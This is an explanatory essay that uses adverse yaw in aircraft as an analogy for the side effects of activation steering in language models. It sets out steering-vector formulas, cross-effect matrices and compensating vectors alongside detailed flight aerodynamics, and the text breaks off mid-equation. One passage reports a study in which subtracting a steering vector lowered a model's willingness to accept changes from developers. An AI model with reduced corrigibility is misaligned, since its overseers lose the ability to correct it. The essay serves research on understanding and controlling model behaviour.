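# Adverse yaw as a model for the side effects of steering language models

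## What adverse yaw and activation steering are, and how they compare

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state. It doesn't require retraining the model or changing the prompt. It also tends to change behaviours that nobody meant to change. For example, a model steered towards short answers may also seem less knowledgeable. Pilots have dealt with a roughly similar problem since the Wright brothers. When a pilot banks an aircraft to turn, the nose first swings away from the turn. This effect is called adverse yaw, and there are reliable ways to correct it. The question is whether the side effects of steering are as predictable and correctable as adverse yaw.

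### Roll, yaw and the controls

An aircraft can rotate in three ways: it can roll (one wing drops as the other rises), yaw (the nose swings left or right) or pitch (the nose moves up or down). *Flight Controls*, a chapter in the handbook for pilots from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, pairs roll with the ailerons, yaw with the rudder and pitch with the elevator. Ailerons are hinged surfaces near the wingtips that move in opposite directions. When the pilot moves the stick to the right, the right aileron goes up and reduces that wing's lift, while the left aileron goes down and increases that wing's lift, so the aircraft rolls right. The rudder is the hinged surface on the tail fin, which the pilot moves with pedals.

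Adverse yaw is the swing of an aircraft's nose away from the direction of a roll. When the aircraft rolls right, its nose first swings left, because the rising wing has more drag than the falling one. This causes sideslip, in which the air meets the aircraft partly from the side. Pilots prevent sideslip by pressing the rudder pedal on the side of the turn as they apply aileron, and they call flight without it "coordinated". Designers also use differential ailerons, which are linked so that the rising aileron moves further than the falling one. According to the FAA, these reduce adverse yaw but do not eliminate it.

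### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for the token, called its activation. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as the token's initial encoding, and every layer reads it and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the "residual stream".

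Because the layers pass information on by addition, an experimenter can add something as well, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. It remains unless a later layer removes it, so an addition meant to change one behaviour is available to every later computation, which is already a reason to expect side effects.

The usual recipe for the addition is a subtraction. The experimenter writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect: one prompt expresses the behaviour, the other its opposite. The model processes both, the experimenter records the activations at a chosen layer, subtracts one from the other, and averages over all N pairs:

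v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The result, v, is the steering vector. It has as many numbers as an activation, so it picks out a direction in the space of possible activations. To steer, the experimenter adds it back at that layer as the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h′ the altered one, and α the steering strength. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it.

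The method dates from 2023, though image-generation researchers had earlier found a direction that corresponded to smiles. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a single pair of prompts, subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adding the difference to a model's activations as it continued the phrase "I hate you because". The steered model produced a declaration of love instead of the insult it produced without steering. In GPT-2-XL, whose activations are lists of 1,600 numbers, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

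Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs instead of one, to average out the peculiarities of individual prompts. The prompts in each pair shared a two-option question but ended in different answer letters, and they took the activations at the letter. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept changes from developers) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had much less effect. Adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. It is not unusual for a steering vector to barely change the behaviour it targets, whereas an aileron that failed to roll the aircraft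 would be considered broken. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that vectors built from multiple-choice questions had no obvious effect on new questions written to resemble real use.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that people use "difference of means" loosely for several methods from that year. One group used the main axis of variation among the paired differences instead of their average. Another shifted the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, instead of shifting the residual stream directly. The plain average is still in use. Ong and colleagues build their vectors from about 50 pairs per behaviour, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) applies the same two formulas, with random vectors of matching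 length as a control.

Steering strength has no natural unit. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference, typically by 1 or −1. Ong and colleagues first scale the vector to length one and then multiply it by a chosen fraction of the typical size of an activation at that layer. The largest fraction that left the text intact was between 0.8% and 6% in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 30% and 80% in Qwen2.5-7B, so a strength that is safe in one model could ruin the text in another. Too much steering ruins the text in any model. Hao and colleagues found that positive steering worked up to a strength of about 2 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and about 6 in the 70-billion-parameter version, after which the effect declined as the output turned to gibberish. Experimenters have to find a model's limit by trial, whereas an aircraft has mechanical stops that limit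 how far its controls can move.

### What a side effect looks like

The 2023 papers reported few side effects. Turner and colleagues wrote that their method preserved performance on off-target tasks, based on tests of general-knowledge completions and of how well the model predicted unrelated text. Panickssery and colleagues saw no significant change on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. These tests measure what a model knows and would not detect a change in its manner or willingness to help. Off-target behaviours, meaning any behaviours other than the one the vector is meant to change, are often of this kind.

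Asking a model to be brief is an everyday example of steering with a side effect. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reply to the same messages with and without an instruction to be concise. A judge model compared each concise reply with its neutral counterpart and picked the one that sounded more expert. The concise reply won 25.6% of the time, compared with the roughly half expected if concision had no effect on apparent expertise. On helpfulness, it won 23.2% of the time.

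That experiment used prompts on short synthetic exchanges, not a steering vector, so it shows that the two qualities are entangled but not what a vector would do. Ong and colleagues did steer a model, Gemma-3-4B, towards minimal answers. Between the lowest and highest strengths they used, its score for giving examples fell by 0.92 on a four-point scale, and its score for initiative fell by 0.90. Both figures come from a much larger cross-effect matrix, a table of how much steering each behaviour changes every other behaviour.

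### The correspondence

The parts of the two systems line up as follows.

| Aircraft | Steered language model | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Aileron | Steering vector | The control the operator means to use |
| Roll | Steered behaviour | The change the operator wants |
| Yaw | Off-target behaviour | What changes as well |
| Rudder | Compensating vector: a second steering vector added to cancel a side effect of the first | A separate control that cancels the unwanted change |
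| Differential ailerons | A reshaped intervention, altered so that it causes less of the side effect | A redesign of the first control |
| Slip indicator | Linear probe: a simple readout that estimates from activations how strongly a behaviour is present | The instrument that registers the unwanted change |

No published work appears to have drawn this analogy. It doesn't support any conclusions about language models, and at best it can help researchers decide what to measure.

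The row for yaw is the weakest part of the comparison. Space has three dimensions, so every rotation of an aircraft is some combination of rotations about three axes, and a pilot who watches all three will not miss any rotation. There is no such complete set of behaviours for a language model, so researchers choose which ones to measure. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven. Cho and colleagues arrived at twelve by surveying 127 papers on conversational agents and merging near-synonyms, while Ong and colleagues fixed a list of 67 before they measured anything. A side effect on a behaviour missing from the list goes unrecorded, however large it is.

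The entries on such a list can also overlap. In the scoring instructions that Ong and colleagues gave their judge model, a minimal answer sticks to what the user asked, and initiative means offering suggestions the user did not ask for. Some of that 0.90 drop in initiative therefore nearly follows from the definitions. Roll and yaw cannot overlap like this, because their axes are at right angles. The loss of apparent expertise looks more like a genuine side effect, but Cho and colleagues suspect that sounding expert takes a certain minimum length. If they are right, the two goals are partly incompatible, and no compensating vector will remove that part of the conflict.

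Aileron produces one main unwanted motion, whereas a single intervention on a model can change many behaviours at once, some of them for the better. In the same prompting experiments, an instruction to be expert made replies seem more efficient (a 66.0% win rate) and less concise (42.5%).

### Four conditions for correction

Adverse yaw can be corrected because it has four properties. Flying manuals do not list them together, and applying them to steering is an inference from the analogy, but experiments on models can test whether each one holds.

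1. The unwanted motion has a known sign. Roll right and the nose swings left; roll left and it swings right. The pilot never has to work out which pedal to press. The equivalent for steering would be to know in advance whether a given vector will raise or lower a given off-target behaviour.

2. Its size varies with flight conditions in a known way. The FAA describes adverse yaw as more pronounced at low airspeed, where the pilot needs larger aileron movements, and especially evident in aircraft with long wings. For a model, the conditions would include the steering strength, the layer, the kind of prompt and the model itself. A side effect that doubles when the strength doubles would be easy to allow for. One that appears with some prompts and reverses with others would not.

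3. A second control acts on it nearly independently. The rudder moves the nose without much disturbing the roll. "Nearly" matters, since an aircraft does start to bank if the pilot holds the rudder over for a few seconds. A compensating vector would have to cancel the side effect and leave the steered behaviour about where it was.

4. The pilot can sense it. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* teaches pilots to notice a push towards the inside of the turn, which indicates a slip, and to read a nose that moves the wrong way on entering a turn as a sign of late rudder. Angle of Attack, a flight-training site, adds the slip indicator, a ball in a curved tube on the instrument panel. A linear probe is the nearest thing a model has to that ball, but the ball responds to a physical force, whereas a probe learns from examples that someone has scored. For Ong and colleagues the scorer was another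 language model, so any mistake in its judgement can carry over into the probe's reading.

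## How adverse yaw arises and how aircraft correct it

Adverse yaw has two causes. One is the difference in drag between the two wings, and the other is the rolling motion itself, which tilts the lift of the two wings in opposite directions. Pilot training tends to cover only the drag, which is enough for knowing which pedal to press but not for understanding why gliders need so much rudder, or why a correction that works at one speed is wrong at another.

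### Unequal drag and tilted lift

Producing lift also produces drag, which aerodynamicists call induced drag, and it grows with the square of the lift. Suppose the pilot rolls right. If each wing starts with lift L, and the ailerons add a small amount ℓ on the left and remove the same amount on the right, the difference in induced drag between the wings is proportional to

(L + ℓ)² − (L − ℓ)² = 4Lℓ

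The extra drag on the left wing pulls the nose left, away from the turn. The result contains L as well as ℓ, so the yaw depends as much on the lift the wing was already carrying as on the ailerons. A wing that carried no lift could roll without this yaw.

An aileron also adds drag by sticking out into the air, and one that goes down usually adds more than one that goes up by the same amount. Barnaby Wainfan, an aerodynamicist who writes Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel* column, notes that people cite this difference more often than any other cause of adverse yaw, although other effects are stronger. A systematic study of roll controls that NACA, NASA's predecessor, began in 1931 supports him. Weick and Jones summarized the study in *Resume and Analysis of N. A. C. A. Lateral Control Research* (1937) and identified the induced effect as the main source of adverse yaw from plain ailerons at small deflections.

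The roll itself tilts the lift. Lift acts at right angles to the oncoming air. The descending wing meets air slightly from below, which tilts its lift forward, and the rising wing meets air slightly from above, which tilts its lift back. In a roll to the right, lift therefore pulls the right wing forward and the left wing back, which again swings the nose left.

The size of the tilt depends on the roll rate p, the wingspan b and the aircraft's forward speed V. The wingtip moves up or down at a speed of pb/2, so the air reaches it at an angle of roughly pb/2V. This angle is about 5 degrees for a 32-foot wing rolling at 30 degrees per second at 61 mph, and about 8 degrees for a glider with a 49-foot wing at the same roll rate and airspeed.

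This effect doesn't require ailerons. Wainfan points out in Kitplanes that a lifting wing would yaw the wrong way even if a device on the tail rolled the aircraft. Weick and Jones discuss a case close to this, floating-tip ailerons, which are wingtip surfaces that carry almost no lift. These pushed the nose slightly towards the turn, but the calculations still showed the aircraft slipping inward as it banked. Weick and Jones attributed the slip to the yaw from the rolling motion and the sideways pull of gravity on a banked aircraft.

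Unequal drag appears as soon as the ailerons move, whereas the tilt builds up with the roll. Once the roll is steady, the descending wing meets the air at a steeper angle and gains lift, which offsets most of the lift difference the ailerons created. The imbalance in induced drag shrinks as a result, but the tilt lasts as long as the roll does. The tilt is usually the larger cause on wings whose span is more than about six times their width from front to back, which is why long-winged gliders need so much rudder. Ailerons with perfectly equal drag would therefore still produce adverse yaw.

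### The yawing-moment equation

Engineers combine these effects in one equation for the yawing moment, N, the turning force that swings the nose left or right:

N = qSb (A·a + P·pb/2V + R·r + B·β)

The factor in front of the brackets sets the scale, where S is the wing area, b is the span, and q is the dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the airspeed. Inside the brackets, a is the aileron deflection, r is the rudder deflection, and β is the angle of sideslip. Rightward is positive throughout, so positive a rolls the aircraft right, positive r comes from the right pedal, and positive β means the air comes from the right of the nose.

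The capital letters are coefficients that engineers measure in a wind tunnel or calculate from the aircraft's shape. A accounts for the unequal drag and P for the tilted lift. Both are negative on an ordinary aircraft. R is positive because the right pedal turns the nose right, and B is positive because the tail fin turns the nose into the wind. A full treatment adds a term for the air's resistance to yawing, which matters little at the start of a roll.

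Coordinated flight means that β is zero, and the nose has no tendency to swing when N is zero. Setting both to zero gives the rudder the pilot needs:

r = −(A·a + P·pb/2V) / R

If the pilot leaves the rudder alone, the nose swings until the fin's push balances the adverse yaw. The same expression, with B in place of R, gives the sideslip at that point. A larger fin reduces the sideslip but can't remove it, because a fin only pushes back when there is some sideslip.

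The terms in the equation add, so engineers can calculate the effect of each control separately and sum the results. Weick and Jones did this for a typical small aircraft of the time, which weighed 1,600 pounds and had a 32-foot wingspan. They calculated what would happen in the first second after the pilot suddenly moved the ailerons by 7.4 degrees in slow flight. The rolling moment alone would move each wingtip 4.7 feet. Adverse yaw would reduce this by 0.47 feet to 4.23 feet, or 15 degrees of bank.

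Adverse yaw therefore reduced this aircraft's roll by a tenth as well as swinging its nose. The loss of roll occurs because most wings slope upwards towards the tips, which is called dihedral. When the nose swings left during a roll to the right, the air strikes the right wing more from below and lifts it, which works against the roll. Another instalment of Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel* describes extreme cases in which the aircraft rolls and turns the wrong way when the pilot moves the stick, because it has strong adverse yaw, a strong dihedral effect and a weak fin. Wainfan's examples are swept-wing aircraft at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and some early ultralights.

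Effects add in this way only within limits. On the plain ailerons that NACA tested, the rolling moment rose in proportion to the deflection up to about 20 degrees. Past that angle, the air separated from the aileron and further deflection added less rolling moment.

### Why slow flight makes it worse

The lift coefficient, C_L, measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed. It is the lift divided by q and by the wing area. In level flight, lift must equal weight, so C_L must rise as the aircraft slows, quadrupling when the speed halves.

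Weick and Jones expressed the induced yaw from equal aileron movements as a simple product:

yawing-moment coefficient = K × C_L × rolling-moment coefficient

K depends mainly on the shape of the wing. For a rectangular wing with a span six times its width and ailerons along the outer 40% of each half, K was −0.216. So at a lift coefficient of 1.0, every unit of rolling moment came with 0.216 units of yawing moment in the wrong direction.

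The table compares the same aircraft in two flight conditions. In both, the pilot banks 15 degrees in one second without using the rudder. The aileron deflections and sideslip angles come from Weick and Jones, and the cruise ratio follows from their formula. The airspeeds follow from the aircraft's weight and wing area at sea level.

| | Cruise | Slow flight without flaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lift coefficient | 0.35 | 1.0 |
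| Airspeed | about 102 mph | about 61 mph |
| Aileron deflection each way | 3.4° | 7.4° |
| Yawing moment per unit of rolling moment | −0.076 | −0.216 |
| Sideslip | 3° | 7° |

These motions are calculated, but similar calculations had agreed satisfactorily with flight measurements on very different kinds of roll control. Weick and Jones also note that the rudder movement a pilot needs is directly proportional to the sideslip the ailerons would cause on their own, so the slow aircraft needs rather more than twice as much rudder.

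A given aileron movement produces the same induced yawing moment at every speed, because the lift coefficient rises as the aircraft slows and exactly offsets the fall in dynamic pressure. At half the speed, however, the same movement produces only a quarter of the rolling moment, and the fin and rudder, which counter the yaw, have a quarter of their force. The pilot then has to move the ailerons further to get the desired roll, which produces more yaw.

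The tilt of the lift follows a similar pattern. It affects all of the wing's lift, and the angle pb/2V is larger at low speed for a given roll rate.

According to an article in Flight Training (2013), a magazine for student pilots, at approach speed the rudder yaws the aircraft about as much as it does in cruise, but the ailerons disturb it much more. Davisson (2011), a flight instructor, writes that adverse yaw "skyrockets" as the aircraft slows for touchdown. A pilot who uses the ailerons to line up with the runway at that point needs much more rudder than usual, and Davisson calls this one of the main reasons that aircraft land crooked.

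### Rudder, and how pilots judge it

The rudder is the most direct correction. Pressing the right pedal moves the rear edge of the rudder to the right, the air pushes the tail left, and the nose swings right. The pilot can choose the direction and amount of yaw, up to the limit of the rudder's travel.

The main drawback of correcting adverse yaw with the rudder is that it takes the pilot's attention. Flight Training (2014) advises pilots never to deflect the ailerons without a matching amount of rudder, except in a deliberate slip, and to use their hands and feet together unconsciously. The right amount differs between aircraft, so pilots have to learn it again for each type. Many find the timing harder than the amount, especially when rolling into and out of turns.

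The rudder also rolls the aircraft as a side effect. Because it sits on the fin, above the middle of the aircraft, its sideways push at first rolls the aircraft slightly away from the turn. If the pilot keeps the pedal down, the nose swings far enough for dihedral to roll the aircraft towards the turn instead. The FAA (2024) describes how these effects can build up in slow flight at high power. The air from the propeller yaws the aircraft, so the pilot holds rudder against it. The rudder causes a roll, so the pilot holds aileron against that and ends up flying level with rudder and aileron crossed.

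Once the aircraft reaches the desired bank, the pilot centers the ailerons and releases the rudder. The roll stops, so a and p in the equation are both zero and there is no adverse yaw to correct. A second article in Flight Training (2014) describes the controls as neutral in an established turn. Some aircraft need a little pressure on the controls to hold a steady turn, but any rudder left over from the roll would push the nose too far into the turn. To roll out, the pilot applies aileron in the opposite direction and presses the other pedal.

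When the amount of rudder is wrong, the pilot feels a sideways push, and the FAA notes that this push only has to be perceptible to be useful. Pilots also have two simple instruments. One is the slip ball, which rests in the middle of its tube when there is no sideways force. If the pilot rolls right without enough rudder, the aircraft slips towards the inside of the turn and the ball moves right. Instructors therefore teach students to "step on the ball", which means pressing the pedal on the side where the ball is.

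Glider pilots usually rely on a yaw string, a short piece of yarn fixed to the outside of the canopy. It streams straight back in coordinated flight. If the air comes from the right, the loose end blows left and the pilot presses the right pedal. The string measures sideslip more directly than the ball does, because it shows the direction of the air, while the ball responds to sideways acceleration.

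Both instruments show an error only after it has begun. A pilot who waits for the ball to move before pressing the pedal will be late on every roll, and may still be pressing when the need has passed. The FAA gives a similar warning about instruments in general: beginners who don't allow for their lag overcorrect and end up "chasing the instruments". Experienced pilots therefore press the pedal by an amount they have learned as they move the stick, then use the ball to adjust the pressure.

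### Changing the ailerons or the fin

Designers can also reduce the yaw at its source. The most common method is differential ailerons, which Wainfan describes as a feature of most aircraft. The de Havilland Tiger Moth, a British training biplane of the 1930s, was one of the first to have them.

Weick and Jones explain differential ailerons by treating an unequal movement as an equal one from a new starting point. Moving one aileron 15 degrees up and the other 5 degrees down is equivalent to moving both 10 degrees in opposite directions from a position 5 degrees up. Raised ailerons reduce the lift near the wingtips, so the ailerons have less lift to interact with and create a smaller imbalance in induced drag. Wainfan's explanation is that the larger upward movement adds drag to the descending wing. Both effects turn the nose towards the turn.

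It's less clear how much difference this makes in practice. According to Wainfan, a properly adjusted linkage can reduce adverse yaw dramatically. In the NACA comparison, differential linkages reduced sideslip only slightly at a lift coefficient of 1.0. But Weick and Jones had chosen most of those linkages to make the stick easier to move, so their results probably understate what a linkage designed to reduce yaw could achieve.

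No adjustment lets this method cancel adverse yaw at every lift coefficient. For a given aileron movement, the raised ailerons change the ratio of yawing to rolling moment by a constant amount, while adverse yaw grows with the lift coefficient. A linkage that exactly cancelled the −0.076 in the cruise column above would still supply only 0.076 against −0.216 in slow flight, leaving about −0.14, or nearly two-thirds of the adverse yaw. Differential linkages also change the force on the stick. If the designer misjudges them, the air can push the stick further over instead of back towards the middle, and lowering the wing flaps can be enough to cause this.

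Frise ailerons have an overhanging front edge. This edge sticks out below the wing and adds drag on the descending side, where the aileron goes up, but stays inside the wing and adds little drag on the other side, where the aileron goes down. An earlier *Wind Tunnel* column in Kitplanes calls them effective but hard to design, since a badly shaped edge can make the aileron jerk the stick.

The NACA results were less favourable. A Frise aileron with a sharp front edge produced slightly less adverse yaw than a plain aileron, but one with a raised front edge produced no reduction. The Frise aileron that Weick and Jones show as an example also began to lose effectiveness at 7 to 10 degrees of upward movement, compared with about 20 degrees for plain ailerons. They considered the Frise aileron's drag a serious disadvantage on fast aircraft.

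Spoilers are plates that rise from the top of the descending wing. They reduce its lift and increase its drag, so they can roll the aircraft and turn its nose in the same direction. They looked promising in wind-tunnel tests, but when NACA fitted them to a Fairchild 22, a small monoplane, the pilots reported that nothing seemed to happen until they had moved the stick a moderate distance, after which the aircraft rolled much faster than they expected. Measurements showed that the roll began about half a second after the spoiler moved. This delay made the aircraft unsafe near the ground because pilots tended to overcontrol.

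The delay was greatest for spoilers near the front of the wing and became negligible towards the back. A spoiler that slid out of a slit 83% of the way back worked well in flight and pushed the nose slightly towards the turn in most conditions, but it caused a small adverse yaw at high lift coefficients with the flaps down. The direction of the side effect is therefore predictable for a given design and flight condition, but it varies between aircraft and can change with speed on the same aircraft.

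Wainfan writes in Kitplanes that tests have found that yaw towards the turn annoys pilots just as much as adverse yaw does. If the yaw towards the turn is strong, the pilot has to press the pedal on the outside of the turn, which feels unnatural.

A bigger tail fin leaves the ailerons unchanged but adds stability, which Wainfan considers the most powerful aid to coordinated turns. Early aircraft had so little of this stability that adverse yaw could swing the nose a long way. Builders of home-made aircraft often fit too small a fin to save weight and drag. Another reason to limit the fin's size is that a larger one makes the aircraft more likely to drift into a gradually tightening spiral if the pilot stops paying attention.

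### Linked controls and yaw dampers

The Wright brothers encountered adverse yaw without knowing this theory. They controlled roll by twisting, or warping, the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. Warping seemed to work when they tested early gliders as kites, but the ropes were keeping the gliders from yawing. In free flight, their 1901 glider sometimes banked one way and turned the other. Wilbur wrote that August that the result "completely upsets our theories" about what made the machine turn.

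The Wright brothers first tried to correct adverse yaw by giving their 1902 glider a tail of two fixed vertical surfaces. This helped briefly but could make matters worse. If the glider began to slide towards its lower wing, the air struck the tail from the side and turned the nose further towards that wing. The lower wing slowed down and lost more lift. Warping the wings to raise it also added drag on that side, which turned the nose even further. The glider would spiral down until a wingtip dug into the sand, which the brothers called "well-digging".

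According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Success! Orville's and Wilbur's 1902 Glider Flights*, Orville proposed making the tail movable, with its own control. Wilbur thought the pilot already had enough to do, so they connected the rudder to the warping wires instead. In October 1902, a single movable rudder replaced the tail's two fixed surfaces. NASA's *unpowered aircraft* describes the result as the first aircraft with active control of roll, pitch and yaw. The brothers' later patent, *Flying-machine*, gives the purpose of the movable vertical surfaces as "counterbalancing any resulting turning force".

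The link solved only the worst of the problem. In a steady turn, the outer wing travels faster than the inner one and produces more lift, so the glider tended to bank more steeply and the pilot had to warp the wings against the turn. The linked rudder then moved against the turn too, and the glider slipped. In 1905 the brothers gave the rudder a separate control.

Some later aircraft again linked the rudder to the ailerons. The Ercoupe, a light aircraft designed to fly without rudder pedals, used a rigid link. Others use a spring, which moves the rudder part of the way and lets the pilot add the rest. The spring makes ordinary turns easier, but a pilot who wants to slip, perhaps to lose height before landing, has to push against it.

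A spring can also feed energy into Dutch roll, a motion in which the aircraft rocks from side to side while its nose swings back and forth. In Kitplanes, Wainfan cites the crash of the M2-F2, an experimental aircraft that relied on the shape of its body for lift. A badly adjusted link between its ailerons and rudder contributed to the crash by aggravating the aircraft's natural Dutch roll.

Mechanical links and differential ailerons are open-loop corrections. The designer fixes in advance how much correction goes with each movement of the stick, and the linkage applies it regardless of where the nose is pointing. A closed-loop correction responds to what the aircraft is doing. For example, the yaw damper, common on airliners, uses a sensor to measure how fast the nose is swinging and a motor to move the rudder against the swing.

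A yaw damper is mainly meant to suppress Dutch roll, but it resists any sudden swing of the nose, including one that the ailerons cause. It needs a sensor, a motor and a way to tell unwanted swings from wanted ones, but no table of how much yaw each aileron movement produces. The nose is supposed to keep moving in a turn, so a damper that opposed all yaw would work against the pilot throughout. Designers therefore filter out slow, steady yaw and pass only quick changes to the rudder. The damper responds only after the nose starts to move, so it limits adverse yaw but doesn't prevent it. Researchers who try to correct a steered model as it generates text face the same choice between a fixed correction and one based on measurement.

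### Why one setting doesn't suit every speed

A small worked example shows how a fixed correction goes wrong. The figures are invented, but the aileron yaw is close to the NACA value for a lift coefficient of 1.0.

| | Roll | Yaw |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of aileron | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| One unit of rudder | −0.05 | +0.50 |

The pilot wants a roll of 1 and no yaw. If a is the amount of aileron and r the amount of rudder, the two requirements are

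1.00a − 0.05r = 1

−0.20a + 0.50r = 0

The second line gives r = 0.4a. Substituting this into the first gives 0.98a = 1, so the pilot needs 1.02 units of aileron and 0.41 of rudder. The extra 0.02 of aileron makes up for the small roll that the rudder causes. Although each control affects both motions, the pilot can set the two motions independently as long as the controls' effects aren't in the same proportion. The calculation for steering vectors has the same form, with more rows and columns.

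Now suppose the aircraft speeds up until its lift coefficient is a quarter of what it was, which in level flight means doubling its speed. The figures in the table are coefficients, with the effect of dynamic pressure already taken out, so three of them stay the same. The yaw from one unit of aileron falls from −0.20 to −0.05. With the old settings, the total yaw is

−0.05 × 1.02 + 0.50 × 0.41 ≈ +0.15

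The roll is still 1, but the nose now swings into the turn. With no rudder it would swing only 0.05 the other way, so at this speed the old correction leaves three times as much unwanted swing as no correction would. The right amount of rudder would be about 0.10.

A designer who had to link the rudder to the ailerons permanently could tune the link for slow flight, for fast flight or for something in between. This is how much yaw would be left over in each case, with the aileron adjusted to keep the roll at 1:

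| Rudder setting | Yaw when slow | Yaw when fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.10, right for fast flight | −0.15 | 0 |
| 0.25, a compromise | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| 0.41, right for slow flight | 0 | +0.15 |

Every fixed setting leaves an error at one speed or the other. In fast flight, even the compromise setting does worse than no rudder. An aircraft with electronic controls can avoid this by measuring the airspeed and adjusting the ratio, much as a pilot does by feel. The electronic correction works because the relationship between speed and adverse yaw is known.

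Some devices may partly adjust themselves to flight conditions. *Aileron Design to Counter Adverse Yaw*, a thesis from Oklahoma State University, tested an aileron that offsets the unequal induced drag by adding drag on the side with less. In the wind tunnel, the design worked over a wide range of speeds, rather than the narrow range originally predicted, because the added drag varied with the conditions. The test used only a model of the wing, so it doesn't show how the device would behave on a complete aircraft.

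### Too much rudder

Over-correcting for adverse yaw causes a skid, in which the nose points too far into the turn and the tail swings towards the outside. The slip ball also moves to the outside. A skid is mostly uncomfortable at cruising speed, but it can be fatal close to a stall.

A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack until the wing stalls, when the air separates from the upper surface and lift falls. An aircraft flying slowly is closer to a stall because it needs a high lift coefficient. Rudder mistakes are therefore most dangerous in slow flight, which is also when the aircraft needs the most rudder.

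The typical accident happens on the last turn before landing. Flight Training describes a pilot who starts the turn too late, or has a tailwind, and overshoots the line of the runway. The pilot banks more steeply to get back to it. A pilot reluctant to bank further so near the ground may press the inside rudder pedal to bring the nose around faster. This speeds up the outer wing and slows the inner one, so the aircraft banks more steeply anyway, and the pilot moves the stick toward the outside of the turn to stop it.

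The two controls are now crossed, and their yawing effects add instead of cancelling. In a right turn, the pilot presses the right pedal and holds the stick to the left. Left aileron causes adverse yaw to the right, the same direction as the yaw from the rudder. With the slow-flight figures from the example, 0.41 units of right rudder and one unit of left aileron each give about 0.20 of yaw into the turn, for a total of 0.40. According to the magazine, crossed controls can produce much more yaw than either control alone.

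The inner wing is then likely to stall first, because it is moving more slowly than the outer wing and its lowered aileron increases the angle at which that part of the wing meets the air. When the inner wing stalls, it drops, and the aircraft can enter a spin, rolling and yawing continuously as it falls.

The roll is hard to stop because a stall removes the wing's natural resistance to rolling. In normal flight, a descending wing meets the air at a steeper angle and gains lift, which slows its descent. Past the stall, a steeper angle means less lift, so a dropping wing drops faster. Weick and Jones found that once this rolling became fast enough, it couldn't be stopped. A pilot's instinct is to lift the low wing with the ailerons, but this causes adverse yaw, which swings the nose towards that wing and can start a spin. According to Wainfan, it can also delay or prevent recovery from a spin.

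## When theory says a side effect of steering can be cancelled

The rudder setting in the flight example took two lines of algebra to work out, because the effects of aileron and rudder add and an engineer can measure each one beforehand. The same algebra gives the strength of a compensating vector if steering vectors behave the same way. Calculus shows that they do for very small pushes. Only experiments can show whether they also do for pushes of the size people use and across different prompts, and experiments so far have given conflicting results.

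### From a push to a side effect

Suppose an experimenter adds αv to the activation h at one layer. Some layers later, the activation is f(h + αv), where f stands for everything the layers in between do. If the push is small, a standard approximation gives

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αWv

W is a Jacobian matrix. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the later activation changes as one number in the earlier activation changes. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, W has nearly 17 million entries. An experimenter can estimate Wv without computing them all, by running the model with and without a small push along v and subtracting the later activations. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand use a related shortcut to find the pushes that change a later layer the most, which takes about 15 passes through the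 model for each pair of layers.

A linear probe has a list of weights, r. It multiplies each weight by the matching number in the activation and adds up the products, an operation with the symbol r·f(h). The push therefore changes the reading by

α r·(Wv)

If r is the probe for an off-target behaviour, the side effect of adding v at strength α is α r·(Wv). It doubles when α doubles and reverses when α changes sign. If the experimenter also adds a second vector u at strength β, the two effects add, and the reading changes by α r·(Wv) + β r·(Wu).

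With several vectors and several probes, these numbers form a cross-effect matrix. The entry mᵢⱼ = rⱼ·(Wvᵢ) is the change in behaviour j from one unit of vector i, and the total change in behaviour j is

Δⱼ = α₁m₁ⱼ + α₂m₂ⱼ + … + αₙmₙⱼ

Each behaviour has one such equation. To cancel the side effects, the operator sets Δ to the desired change for the steered behaviour and to zero for all the others, then solves for the strengths. The matrix entries can also come from scoring finished answers, as Ong and colleagues did.

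The equations have one unknown for each vector, so changing one of Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours while keeping the other 66 fixed would generally take 67 linearly independent vectors. An operator who cares about only three behaviours needs three vectors, but the other behaviours may change.

Sometimes no set of strengths works, however many vectors there are. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, a model that must represent three independent concepts in only two dimensions. If the three probe directions are equally long and 120 degrees apart, they add up to zero, so any push that raises one reading by 1 lowers the other two by a total of 1. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but models also represent many concepts in them.

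### A worked example with brevity and expertise

The figures here are invented. An operator wants shorter answers that sound just as expert, and has two vectors with these effects per unit of strength:

| | Brevity | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity vector | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Expertise vector | −0.3 | +0.8 |

Let a be the strength of the brevity vector and b the strength of the expertise vector. Brevity should rise by 1 and expertise should stay where it is:

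1.0a − 0.3b = 1

−0.4a + 0.8b = 0

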